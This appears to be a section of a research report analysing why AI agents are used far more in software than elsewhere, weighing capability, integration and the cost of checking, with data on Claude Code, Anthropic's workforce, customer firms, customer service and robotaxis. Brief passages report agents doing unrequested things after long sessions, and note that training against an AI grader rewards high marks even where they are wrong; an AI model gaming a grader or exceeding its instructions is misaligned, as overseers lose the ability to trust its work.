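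For these reasons, neither figure is a capability horizon. The chat data are more useful for comparing software with other work in the same product. Claude judged 61% of software requests successful, compared with 78% of requests about everyday personal matters. The software requests were longer (3.3 hours versus 1.8), but success in chat falls by only about one percentage point for each extra hour, so length explains little of the difference. By this measure, an unusually high success rate doesn't explain software's large share of chat. However, Claude may judge advice more leniently than code, because a crash is clear evidence that code has failed.

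Success was high on data entry workers' main task, so a clerk could probably paste an invoice into a chat and get the right figures back. Someone would still have to enter them in the accounting program, so the limit for this part of the job looks more like integration than capability.

### The same output in chat and in Claude Code

Claude Code removes much of that copying and pasting, at least for work that consists of files. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, and higher for 26 of 31 types of output. For scripts and short pieces of code, the difference was 0.53 points.

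About a third of the average gap arises because people ask Claude Code for different things. The other two-thirds, or about 0.25 points, arises because they delegate more of the work on the same tasks. Blog posts are a clear example because they have nothing to do with programming. The median conversation that produced one in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt.

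Better models explain some of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This comparison holds the model fixed but not the output. If differences in output account for a third of the gap among Sonnet conversations too, about 0.17 points would remain with both held fixed, which is only 4% of the scale's range.

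Integration probably explains part of the remaining gap. Someone writing a company blog post in chat has to paste in notes, correct the draft and copy the result somewhere else. In Claude Code, the agent can open a folder that holds the notes, earlier posts and a style guide, then save the draft there. But people who write blog posts in a programmer's tool differ from typical bloggers. They may have detailed instructions ready, or a program that sends the prompt for them, and they may be more willing to accept a first draft.

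The published comparison can't separate these explanations. That would require giving the same people the same tasks in both products, or following them as they switched. If confident users prefer Claude Code, the gap overstates the effect of the product. The gap could also understate it. More than half of Claude Code sessions run on Opus, so those that run on Sonnet may involve simpler work that leaves Claude less to decide.

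Within chat and Cowork, people stay closely involved in more valuable work. In work conversations that match the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those that match the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. A stakes limit would produce this pattern if errors in well-paid work do more harm. The pattern could also arise because complicated work needs more explanation.

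### What programmers' tools give an agent

Much of Claude Code's advantage comes from tools that programmers built for themselves long before AI agents existed. One is the terminal, where a user types commands and programs print text in response. An agent can use it to search files, run a program and read the error message without finding a button on a screen. The terminal gives the agent access to many programs through a single connection, and the agent can save a working sequence of commands and run it again.

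Developers designed most office systems for people looking at a screen. An agent can operate these systems with a mouse and keyboard, but its time horizon is much shorter when it does. It can use a programming interface instead if the supplier offers one and the firm pays someone to connect it.

Version control software, usually Git, records every change to a project's files. An agent can work on a separate copy without changing anyone else's version. A person can then see which lines the agent changed, and accept or reject them. If a fault appears later, they can restore the old files with a command.

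This reduces the loss from errors, which lowers the success rate an agent needs. If version control cuts the loss from a failure from four times the gain from a success to the same amount as that gain, the required rate falls from 80% to 50%. With a slope of 0.6, the longest task worth delegating then becomes about five times as long, with no change in the model. Office work has some equivalents, such as the version history in a document editor. But a firm can't take back an email that a customer has read, and it has to ask a supplier to return a mistaken payment.

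Automated tests are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. An agent can run them, see what failed and try again before anyone looks at its work. Suppose an agent gets a change right 60% of the time, the tests catch 90% of its failures, and it may make up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, it delivers a correct change 89% of the time and a faulty one that passes the tests 6% of the time. In the remaining 5% of cases, all three attempts fail the tests. Without tests, 40% of the changes that reached a person would be faulty.

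Real agents gain less than this, because they often fail repeatedly at the same task. Tests also miss some problems. METR found that code could pass them and still not be good enough for maintainers to accept.

A software project also usually keeps much of the context an agent needs in one place, including the code, the reasons for past changes and the known bugs. In an office, the same kind of knowledge is scattered across mailboxes, meetings and people's memories.

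Other fields could build similar tools. An accounting system could hold an agent's invoice entries as drafts until a clerk approved them, and automatically compare each one with the purchase order. The comparison would catch a wrong amount, but it would miss an agreement made by telephone to pay the invoice late. Software's advantages therefore come largely from its tools, and only partly from the nature of the work. These advantages also don't extend to everything programmers do. Git can restore the code from before a faulty release, but not the customer data that the release deleted.

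### Whether people outside software succeed with Claude Code

Tests and version control also leave evidence of whether a session succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses that evidence to compare users of the same product across roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A session counts as a verified success if a classifier judges that the user achieved their aim and there is at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching change saved in version control, or the user's explicit confirmation.

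Anthropic had Claude infer each user's occupation from evidence such as the files and vocabulary in the session, which was possible for about 70% of sessions. Writing code didn't count as evidence of being a programmer, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer.

| Measure | Software occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 30% | 26% |
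| Verified success, sessions that produced code | 34% | 29% |
| At least partial success, sessions that produced code | 89% | 88% |

In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers on verified success, and managers did slightly better than software workers. This strict measure may understate success in other professions, because people in them are probably less likely to write tests or use version control. The gap almost disappears on a looser measure of success.

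Knowledge of the problem made more difference than occupation. Claude rated users' expertise at the particular task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or higher did so in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5 to 7%.

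Users with more expertise also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of this difference comes from the kinds of sessions experts have. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this comes to 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the raw figures.

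People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, roughly twice as many as when the user kept control of execution.

These results probably make success outside software look easier than it would be for most office workers. The lawyers and accountants in the data chose to use a programmer's tool. Claude could also identify their occupations most easily when their sessions were full of specialised files and terms, which likely come from people who know their subject. The expertise ratings depend partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. The study also leaves out sessions in which a program runs Claude Code automatically, which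 make up a substantial share of its use.

Even so, the study is evidence that agents can work well for people who aren't programmers. It suggests that programmers' much higher rate of use is due more to how much of their job is code than to skill at directing agents. Most of the sessions were about software, so they don't show that an agent could negotiate a lawyer's contracts. They show a way around some integration limits, though, because a clerk who knows the rules for checking invoices could have an agent write a program that applies them.

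Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions over the seven months, and the fastest-growing groups of users outside software worked in management, sales and law.

### Agents in Anthropic's own departments

Anthropic gives some idea of what happens when almost everyone in a firm has access to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined the company's employment and usage records with surveys and 17 interviews. An earlier Anthropic study (2025) surveyed only engineers and researchers. The company is far from typical because its staff build the product they use. One employee also described constant pressure to work fast and use Claude for everything, so some of the use may reflect the company's expectations more than the agents' value.

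By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the company assumes that people work 40 hours a week and adds up the running time of every agent, including those started by other agents, but leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. Six times 40 is 240 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week, so people must often run several agents at once. The ratio doesn't measure how much work agents do, because an agent can finish a day's work in an hour or spend the hour failing.

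Agents spread beyond the technical departments. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, non-technical employees went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, presumably per person. One sales representative built a dashboard and a sales-tracking system in three to four hours. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that non-technical staff also have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and brief them before meetings. People still handle sales calls and interviews, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

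Output per person rose in every department for which Financial Express gives figures, though by very different amounts.

| Output per person | May 2026 compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code changes saved by engineers | 5.1 times |
| Data queries by data scientists | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed by legal staff | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed by salespeople | 1.7 times |
| Hires by recruiters | 1.4 times |
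| Invoices processed by accounts payable staff | 1.4 times |

Software leads even in a firm where access is easy. Research departments also had 19 hours of agent work for every human hour, so the ratio in the rest of the company must be below six. Lack of access is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for software's lead. But differences among the other departments don't closely match differences in either capability or stakes. Errors in contracts can be expensive, yet legal staff gained much more than the people who process invoices.

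Demand may explain some of these differences. An accounts department can process only the invoices that arrive, so its output per person can rise only if more arrive or fewer people process them. The company was also growing quickly, which would bring in more contracts and deals even without agents. A programmer can also save the same work as one large change or five small ones.

The evidence is better for engineers, because Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't. The adopters produced much more code after adoption. Engineers with ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt agents, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the agents' effect. Human and agent code didn't differ on several measures of later correction or deletion, so it is less likely that the extra code was simply worse.

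### Human attention as the limit

Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention became the limit on agents' output as agents produced more. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The share of interactive sessions that people spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

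The 80% waiting time is less wasteful than it sounds. If an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for a reply, it waits half the time. If the agent becomes four times faster, it works for 2.5 minutes and waits 80% of the time, even though the person replies just as quickly. An employee with five such sessions open would have one agent working at a time, on average. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter little, because leaving an agent waiting costs far less than leaving an employee waiting. What a firm gets from each hour of its employees' attention is a better measure than how busy its agents are.

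A shortage of time to check agents' work would favour software even if agents were equally good at everything. In one hour, an employee could check about 17 software fixes that each take 20 minutes to write and 3.5 minutes to check, replacing nearly six hours of work. If a contract takes an hour to draft and half an hour to check, the employee could check only two in that hour, replacing two hours of work. Better models would not change this much unless they also made the work easier to check or reliable enough to leave unchecked.

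Giving agents the information they need also takes people's attention, and is part of the work of integrating them. Anthropic has reduced this effort partly by changing how its employees work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company discourages them from working privately in unrecorded meetings and direct messages. At such a firm, an agent would be more likely to have a record of the telephone call in which a supplier agreed to late payment, but employees would have to accept much less privacy.

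The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown and hired more people in non-technical roles. Meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone, which suggests that as agents do more of the work, people spend more time agreeing on what the agents should do.

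## What firms and workers say limits the use of agents

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that human attention limits how much agents achieve at Anthropic, and people at other firms describe a similar limit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews with leaders, middle managers and front-line staff at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the companies range from start-ups built around AI to century-old firms, and include law practices, dental groups and a trucking company. Interviews can reveal why a firm didn't take its use of AI further, which usage records can't, but people may not know the real reason or may prefer a more flattering one.

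The researchers also coded close to 300 uses of AI, scoring each for the value the firm reported and for how much the organisation had to change to get it. The most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. This suggests that firms get more from a model once they rearrange work around it, which fits an integration limit. But firms are more willing to reorganise for a use that already looks valuable, so the pattern doesn't show that reorganising for the other uses would have been worthwhile.

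### Obstacles at Anthropic's customers

The business publication Inc. Russia reports how often interviewees mentioned each obstacle, and says weak models were not among the main ones. The table groups the obstacles under the three limits.

| Obstacle | Mentions | Limit it fits best | Limit it may also reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of output that people must review | 49 | Stakes | Capability |
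| Staff resistance | 43 | Integration | Stakes |
| Expert review and testing | 42 | Stakes | Capability |
| Customer scepticism | 13 | Stakes | Capability |
| Regulation | 4 | Stakes | Integration, where a rule restricts access to data |

These counts are of mentions, so they show which obstacles came up most often but not how many firms each one stopped. Two of the three most common obstacles are the hours it takes to check agents' work and the skill that checking requires. A firm can't solve the skill problem by hiring more junior staff.

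Checking counts as a stakes limit because nobody would check work whose errors had no consequences. But the amount of checking also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If an agent drafts 200 letters a day and 5% contain a mistake, ten bad letters would go out each day unless someone read all 200. If only 0.1% contain a mistake, there is about one bad letter per working week, and a firm might read only a sample. Interviewees who complain about the amount of review are therefore describing the model's unreliability as well as the consequences of its mistakes.

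Checking rarely cancelled the whole benefit, though. Inc. Russia reports that checking used up the time saved in 5% of uses, or about 15 of roughly 300. It also reports that 55% of uses increased output or improved its quality, 19% had no tangible effect, and 8% had an unclear effect. In the other 6%, other stages of the work held back the result. Firms have probably abandoned some uses where checking took too long, so the true number is likely to be higher than 15.

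Some of the unclear effects may be gains that did not reach the firm. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study, mentions a manager who complained that employees saved ten hours a week with AI and spent that time walking their dogs.

### Staff resistance

Staff resistance fits none of the three limits perfectly. Qubit reports that managers' automation projects often stall because they need experts to build the system, and the experts don't want to build their own replacement. One interviewee compared helping to digging one's own grave. If an expert won't explain how to handle unusual cases, the agent lacks context, which is an integration limit. But unlike a missing login, this resistance may grow as models improve, because a more capable agent is a greater threat to the expert's job.

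Workers whom managers call resistant may disagree with them about how much is at stake. Inc. Russia describes a company that hoped to avoid 90% of its planned hiring of claims processors. After automation, checking a claim was supposed to take two minutes, but staff still spent more than ten on some claims. If a claim used to take 20 minutes, for example, two-minute checks would let the company handle the same number of claims with a tenth as many people, which matches its plan, while ten-minute checks would require half as many.

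Whether the staff were wrong depends on what they found in the extra eight minutes. If they caught one more bad claim in every 100, each catch took 800 minutes of a reviewer's time, or about 13 hours. That is worthwhile if a bad claim costs $5,000, but not if it costs $50. Slow checks protected the staff's jobs, and the managers had an interest in believing that fast checks were safe. Comparing the errors each kind of check misses would settle the matter better than asking either group.

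At another company, resistance led managers to drop an agent already in use. Managers elsewhere considered giving expert reviewers gift cards to accept an automated approval process, according to Under30CEO.

### Missing firms and outsourced work

Anthropic interviewed only firms that still used Claude. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out that this leaves out firms that tried it and quit, which can greatly skew the count of obstacles. Suppose 100 firms try an agent. For 50, the main problem is that the agent fails too often, and for the other 50 it is the burden of checking its work. If 80% of the first group quit but only 20% of the second do, 10 firms with a failing agent and 40 with a checking problem remain. An interviewer would find the checking problem four times as common, even though the two problems began equally common. The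 interviewed firms' light emphasis on capability is therefore weak evidence that capability rarely limits use.

What the interviewed firms did with outsourced work is better evidence about capability. Nine of them cut back on contractors, including developers, customer service agents, lawyers and administrative staff. Qubit reports that one financial company parted with well over a hundred foreign contractors who processed data or wrote software. The researchers think this happened because firms had outsourced tasks that are easy to describe precisely, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's question, and a task that a firm can give to a contractor abroad can also be given to an AI.

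A firm that outsources its invoice processing has already written down the rules, given outsiders access to the accounting program and decided how to check the finished work. An agent needs the same things, so replacing a contractor takes much less preparation than replacing an employee. If agents can take over such work, limited model ability isn't the reason employees have kept similar work. But some of the contractors wrote software, so not all of these cuts are evidence about other fields.

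Stakes also depend on what would happen without an agent. In one example from Under30CEO, a dental office has an AI agent answer late-night calls that would otherwise go to voicemail. Some patients would hang up rather than leave a message, so the office may gain even if the agent handles a fair number of calls badly. At midday, the same agent would replace a receptionist who rarely makes mistakes, so it would need to be far more reliable.

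### What the builders of agents report

Engineers who build agents give a different answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use, and the models are from 2025. Respondents came largely through the researchers' networks, a Berkeley course and industry events. Most of the researchers work at universities and some at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and none of them sells Claude.

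The agents in this sample are spread across several fields rather than concentrated in software. Of the 69 agents for which respondents gave a field, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services, with some agents counted in several fields. Technology leads finance by only about three agents. In Anthropic's records, by contrast, finance accounts for no more than a few percent of tool calls. Both findings can be true because Pan and colleagues count each agent once, however often it acts, while Anthropic's figure counts tool calls.

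Most of the agents had little freedom. Among the 60 for which respondents gave a figure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In Claude Code, a typical prompt from an expert user leads to about 12 actions, which is more than ten steps if a step is roughly one action. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task, but it can't change the order or decide that another question matters more.

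An unreliable agent becomes usable when it is limited to a few steps between human checks. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, the agent gets ten steps in a row right 82% of the time, but 50 in a row only 36% of the time. A person who corrects the work after every ten steps keeps an early mistake from spoiling the rest, but is interrupted five times in 50 steps, and these interruptions cause the shortage of attention.

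Reliability was the practitioners' main difficulty. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on its use as well as its capability. An agent that is right 95% of the time might be excellent for suggesting background reading but unacceptable for approving insurance payments.

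Pan and colleagues also describe three kinds of reliability problem from their interviews, which correspond fairly well to the three limits. Seven teams lacked good enough tests of their agent and relied on experts to review its work, which is a checking problem. Five teams saw errors increase as tasks became more complex, which is a capability problem. Older computer systems and their security rules also restricted what the agent could do at five teams. Twelve teams had at least one of these problems and four had more than one, so a survey that allowed only one answer would have missed problems at a third of them.

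Some restrictions that look like missing access are deliberate. One team gave its agent read-only access to the company's live systems, so it can write a bug report for an engineer but can't fix the bug. The team could grant write access in minutes, but it doesn't want to, because a mistake in a live system would do too much damage. A researcher who saw only the permissions would record an integration limit, and might expect a simple technical change to remove it.

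Better models do not always increase the use of agents. Teams write their instructions and tests around how a particular model behaves, and these can stop working with a new model. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones for this reason. If use is slow to grow after a clearly better model is released, the reason could be that firms are still rebuilding their systems.

### Why surveys disagree about the main obstacle

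Anthropic and a research partner surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. The leaders named integration (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%) as challenges, all of which are integration limits as defined here. Anthropic similarly concluded from an earlier analysis of API traffic that complex uses depend on giving models the right context, which may require some firms to modernise their data at considerable cost.

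Builders cite reliability, technical leaders cite integration, and users cite checking. Each group names the part of the problem that it has to solve. Engineers see agents fail, technical leaders pay to connect them to old systems, and employees have to read what they produce. The timing may also matter, since the builders answered in 2025 and Anthropic's account of its customers appeared in November 2026. As agents fail less and firms give them more to do, people would have more output to check, so complaints would shift from failure to review even if nothing else changed.

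Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answers. A customer who blames old systems or slow colleagues may still buy more from Anthropic, while one who blames the model may switch to a competitor. There is no sign that Anthropic altered its results, but it has less reason to look for former customers.

### Agents by business function

McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, has much broader data, though it relies on respondents' descriptions of their own organisations. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

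IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the shares by business function, from 1,719 responses in May and June.

| Business function | Respondents whose organisation is scaling agents in it |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

The first three shares are too close to rank, because random variation could move each by about 1.5 percentage points. The comparison also favours functions that every organisation has. A hospital, for example, has an IT department and documents to manage, but it has no factory and may have no software engineers. The figures for software engineering and manufacturing therefore understate use among organisations that have those functions.

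Since 36% of respondents work for large organisations, the two headline figures imply that about 28% of all respondents are scaling agents somewhere. Even in IT, the function with the highest share, the figure is less than half of that. Firms are evidently starting with different functions, and software's dominance of agents' actions must come mostly from some firms' heavy use of coding agents.

Knowledge management includes finding and summarising a firm's own documents. As in software, the work is often easy to check, because a reader who doubts an answer can open the document it came from. The agent usually only needs to read, so it can't do much damage by itself. A high share for knowledge management fits the view that firms use agents where work is easy to check and mistakes do little harm, though agents' good language skills would also explain it.

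The difference between large and small organisations is harder to explain by capability, since both can buy the same models. Large firms have more money to connect agents to their systems and more repetitive work to justify the expense, which suggests that integration explains the difference. But large firms also have more departments, and a respondent may report scaling agents if only one department has done so. If each department had a 5% chance of scaling agents, at least one would do so in 23% of firms with five departments and 40% of firms with ten.

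### Developers' oversight of production code and prototypes

Differences between business functions reflect a mix of capability, access and stakes, but programmers' accounts of their own work allow a comparison within one domain. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers, and most of the 17 used agents every day.

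When working on existing software that other people depend on, the developers split the work into small tasks for agents that could be tested separately and changed only a few files. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's.

When building prototypes, developers gave agents much more freedom and checked less. One called this autonomy "unrestricted". Another, who builds demonstrations and doesn't care about their design, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Dhanorkar and colleagues describe how much control developers kept but don't report how long the agents ran.

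The contrast suggests that stakes limit autonomy even in software. The developers had broadly the same models and tools in both situations, but a flaw in a shared system could affect customers and other teams, whereas one in a prototype might just spoil a demonstration. But existing systems are also harder for agents, because a change to a large system can break a module that the agent never opened, and a prototype has few older parts to break. The remark about not caring about design is therefore the most direct evidence for stakes, since the reason given was the lack of consequences.

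Developers also kept tasks small because agents became less reliable the longer they worked. One found that an agent would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and choose differently. Another saw that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began to do things he had not asked for. These complaints concern models from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

Developers discussed reviewing more than any other form of oversight. It took longer than a single check because, when an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else. If a 20-minute fix takes three 3.5-minute reviews instead of one, the success rate needed to make delegation worthwhile rises from 18% to just over 50%.

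Many developers save time by reading test results instead of code. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. Automated tests would then allow agents far more autonomy without any change to the agents themselves. But the tests could miss problems, as they did in METR's trial.

### Cheap checking as a common cause

Tests help programmers use models and also help companies train them. A company can give a model a programming task, have it make several attempts, run the tests on each, and adjust the model to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Because the tests run automatically, the company can repeat this for a very large number of tasks.

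The same method would be very expensive for contracts if lawyers had to mark the attempts. With 10,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and half an hour to mark each attempt, the marking would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years for one lawyer. A second AI model could do some of the marking, but the company would then be training the first model to get high marks from the second, even where those marks are wrong.

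Long time horizons and wide use could therefore both result from work being easy to check, without either causing the other. Researchers also build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to score, as METR notes, so most of their measurements come from tasks where both effects are strongest.

The interviews by Pan and colleagues provide some support. They describe coding as a rare case in which compiling the program and running tests verifies the work. Most of the agents they studied had no fast, automatic signal of whether their work was correct, and the insurance agent's mistakes showed up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan. That agent maintained computer infrastructure in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked its changes. This is consistent with the argument, though it is only one case.

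Software work was quick to check long before programmers used agents heavily. Programmers already had tests and version control in 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, GPT-4 would have had an 18% chance of completing a 20-minute fix, so if checking the result took 3.5 minutes, delegating would have saved almost no time on average. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed about 96% of the time and save an average of nearly 16 minutes per attempt. Since the checking time is the same in both cases, the whole gain comes from the longer horizon.

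This is a good reason to reject the strongest version of the common-cause argument, in which horizons have no effect on use. A weaker version could still be true, because growth over time in one domain doesn't explain the differences between domains. Coding agents also got better tools and easier access over the same three years, so integration may explain part of the growth in their use.

Another difficulty is that the person who trains a model and the person who uses it don't always find its work equally hard to check. The table gives an example of each combination of easy and hard checking.

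| | Cheap for the user to check | Expensive for the user to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap for the developer to score | Fixing a bug that a test reproduces | Answering a new scientific question, after training on old ones with known answers |
| Expensive for the developer to score | Choosing a layout for a slide, which the user can judge at a glance | Advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit |

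If horizons decide where people use agents, use should be high for both tasks in the top row. If it depends instead on how hard the work is for users to check, use should be high for both tasks in the left column. Both explanations predict heavy use for bug fixes and little for legal advice, so only the other two tasks can distinguish between them.

People also sometimes delegate more when they are less able to check the work. Several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they trusted agents when working with unfamiliar tools. One released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding it plausible. If this is common, people may respond to work that is hard to check by leaving it unchecked as well as by delegating less, and counts of how much they delegate would not distinguish checked work from unchecked work.

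### Data that could separate the explanations

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure, for the same tasks, how likely the agent is to succeed, how long a person takes to check its work, and how often people delegate the task when they could. Each existing source provides only one or two of these measurements, and only a few small studies, such as METR's repository trial, have timed the checking.

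After a much better model comes out, researchers could track how much work firms delegate to agents in fields where checking that work takes a long time. If firms already have the necessary access and each check takes as long as before, a rise in delegation would be evidence that short time horizons had been limiting it. If law firms delegated no more contracts after the horizon for contract work had doubled twice, checking or liability would be the more likely limit. Researchers would have to give firms enough time to adapt their systems to the new model.

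Changing the effort of checking while keeping the model fixed is harder. A firm could compare software projects that have good tests with projects that have few, but agents also use tests to correct themselves, so they would succeed more often where the tests are good. An experiment could avoid this by letting the agent run the tests every time and showing the results to a random half of the reviewers. The agent's success rate would be the same for both groups, and only the reviewers' work would differ.

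Under the formula for delegation with checks, if the test results cut checking time from half to a quarter of the time a person would take to do the task, the success rate needed falls from 50% to 25%. With a slope of 0.6, people could then delegate tasks about 3.6 times as long. The same gain would otherwise require the horizon to double 1.8 times, which takes about seven months at a four-month doubling time. If reviewers who see the test results don't delegate longer tasks than reviewers who don't see them, checking time matters less than the developers in these interviews believe.

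## Domains where capability and deployed autonomy come apart

In some fields, agents have much more or much less autonomy than their time horizons would suggest, which makes it easier to see which other limits matter. AI customer service agents close many cases with nobody checking their replies, though few firms would trust them with a day's work. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, where a mistake can kill. But only a few vetted users can use the full abilities of the strongest cyber models, and doctors still sign prescriptions that a language model could prepare.

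### Customer service

Most customer service cases are short. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. It said customers now settled their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. If a typical case takes a person 11 minutes, an agent needs a horizon of only about 25 minutes to succeed at two-thirds of such cases, assuming a slope of 0.6.

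The models of early 2024 had time horizons of under 4 minutes on software tasks, which would predict success on less than 30% of 11-minute tasks. Klarna's assistant may have done better because an employee spends part of those 11 minutes looking things up or waiting for the customer to type. Klarna's figure may also include customers who left without an answer, since an agent can handle a chat without resolving the problem.

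Much of the disagreement about how well customer service agents work comes from whether a conversation that never reached a person counts as resolved. *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (Aissist.io, 2026) compared more than 40 sources and found that counting all such conversations adds 20 to 40 percentage points to the reported rate. Vendors advertise resolution rates of 67 to 90%, often from their most favourable deployments, while broader collections of results put the median for simple first-line cases near 41%. Aissist.io, which sells customer service agents, treats the 41% as a rough floor. But some publishers use the same figure for conversations that never reached a person, so the true median resolution rate could be lower.

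A firm can make a poor agent look good by counting customers who give up as successes. *New Study Finds AI Resolves Issues, but Quietly Breaks Loyalty* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US consumers by Gladly, another vendor, found that 40% of customers who could not reach a person gave up or bought elsewhere. Suppose an agent resolves 41 of 100 cases and the other 59 customers cannot reach a person. At the survey's rate, about 24 of them would give up or buy elsewhere. If the firm counted those 24 as successes, it would report a resolution rate of 65%, close to the bottom of the range that vendors advertise.

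An agent that resolves 41% of cases can still be worth using if people take over the rest. Aissist.io estimates that in many firms that sell to other businesses, a resolution by an agent costs about $5 and one by a person about $30. At those rates, 100 cases cost $3,000 if people handle them all. If the agent tries each case first, its 41 resolutions cost $205 and the remaining 59 cases cost $1,770, which saves about a third. The saving disappears only if the agent's failed attempts make each remaining case 58% more expensive, for example because the customer arrives angry and has to start again.

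Handovers from automated support to a person often go badly. Liveops (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who had recently used both kinds of support. Only 10% said that the handover always went smoothly, and 59% found it difficult because they had to explain the problem again. Liveops provides human customer service staff, so it benefits from this result. A firm could fix the problem without improving the model by passing the conversation to the employee along with the customer.

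Access to a firm's systems matters more than smooth handovers. Aissist.io estimates that letting an agent issue refunds, change accounts and rebook appointments, rather than only look up information, adds 20 to 30 percentage points to its resolution rate. On 11-minute cases, that would raise the rate from 41% to 61–71%, the same gain as lengthening the model's time horizon from about 7 minutes to 18–31 minutes. Aissist.io also puts resolution at 70–84% in online retail but only 40–60% in telecoms, utilities, healthcare and insurance. It attributes the difference to scattered data, regulation and less clear requests. These ranges don't fit well with an overall median of 41%, so the order of the industries is more credible than the percentages.

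Klarna later partly reversed its policy. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. The AI assistant still answered routine questions alone, but the reversal changed who took over when it fell short.

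Integration best explains why agents still can't close some cases, although capability must also matter for unclear or unusual requests. Firms accept so many failures because the stakes are low. A customer who gets a useless answer about a delivery is the person best placed to notice, and can usually ask again. The firm doesn't need to pay anyone to check each reply if customers can easily reach its staff.

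### Driverless taxis

A passenger can't correct a driving mistake in the same way, yet Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 US metropolitan areas with Waymo's commercial service at the start of September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was adding this coverage in California, Nashville and Orlando in late October.

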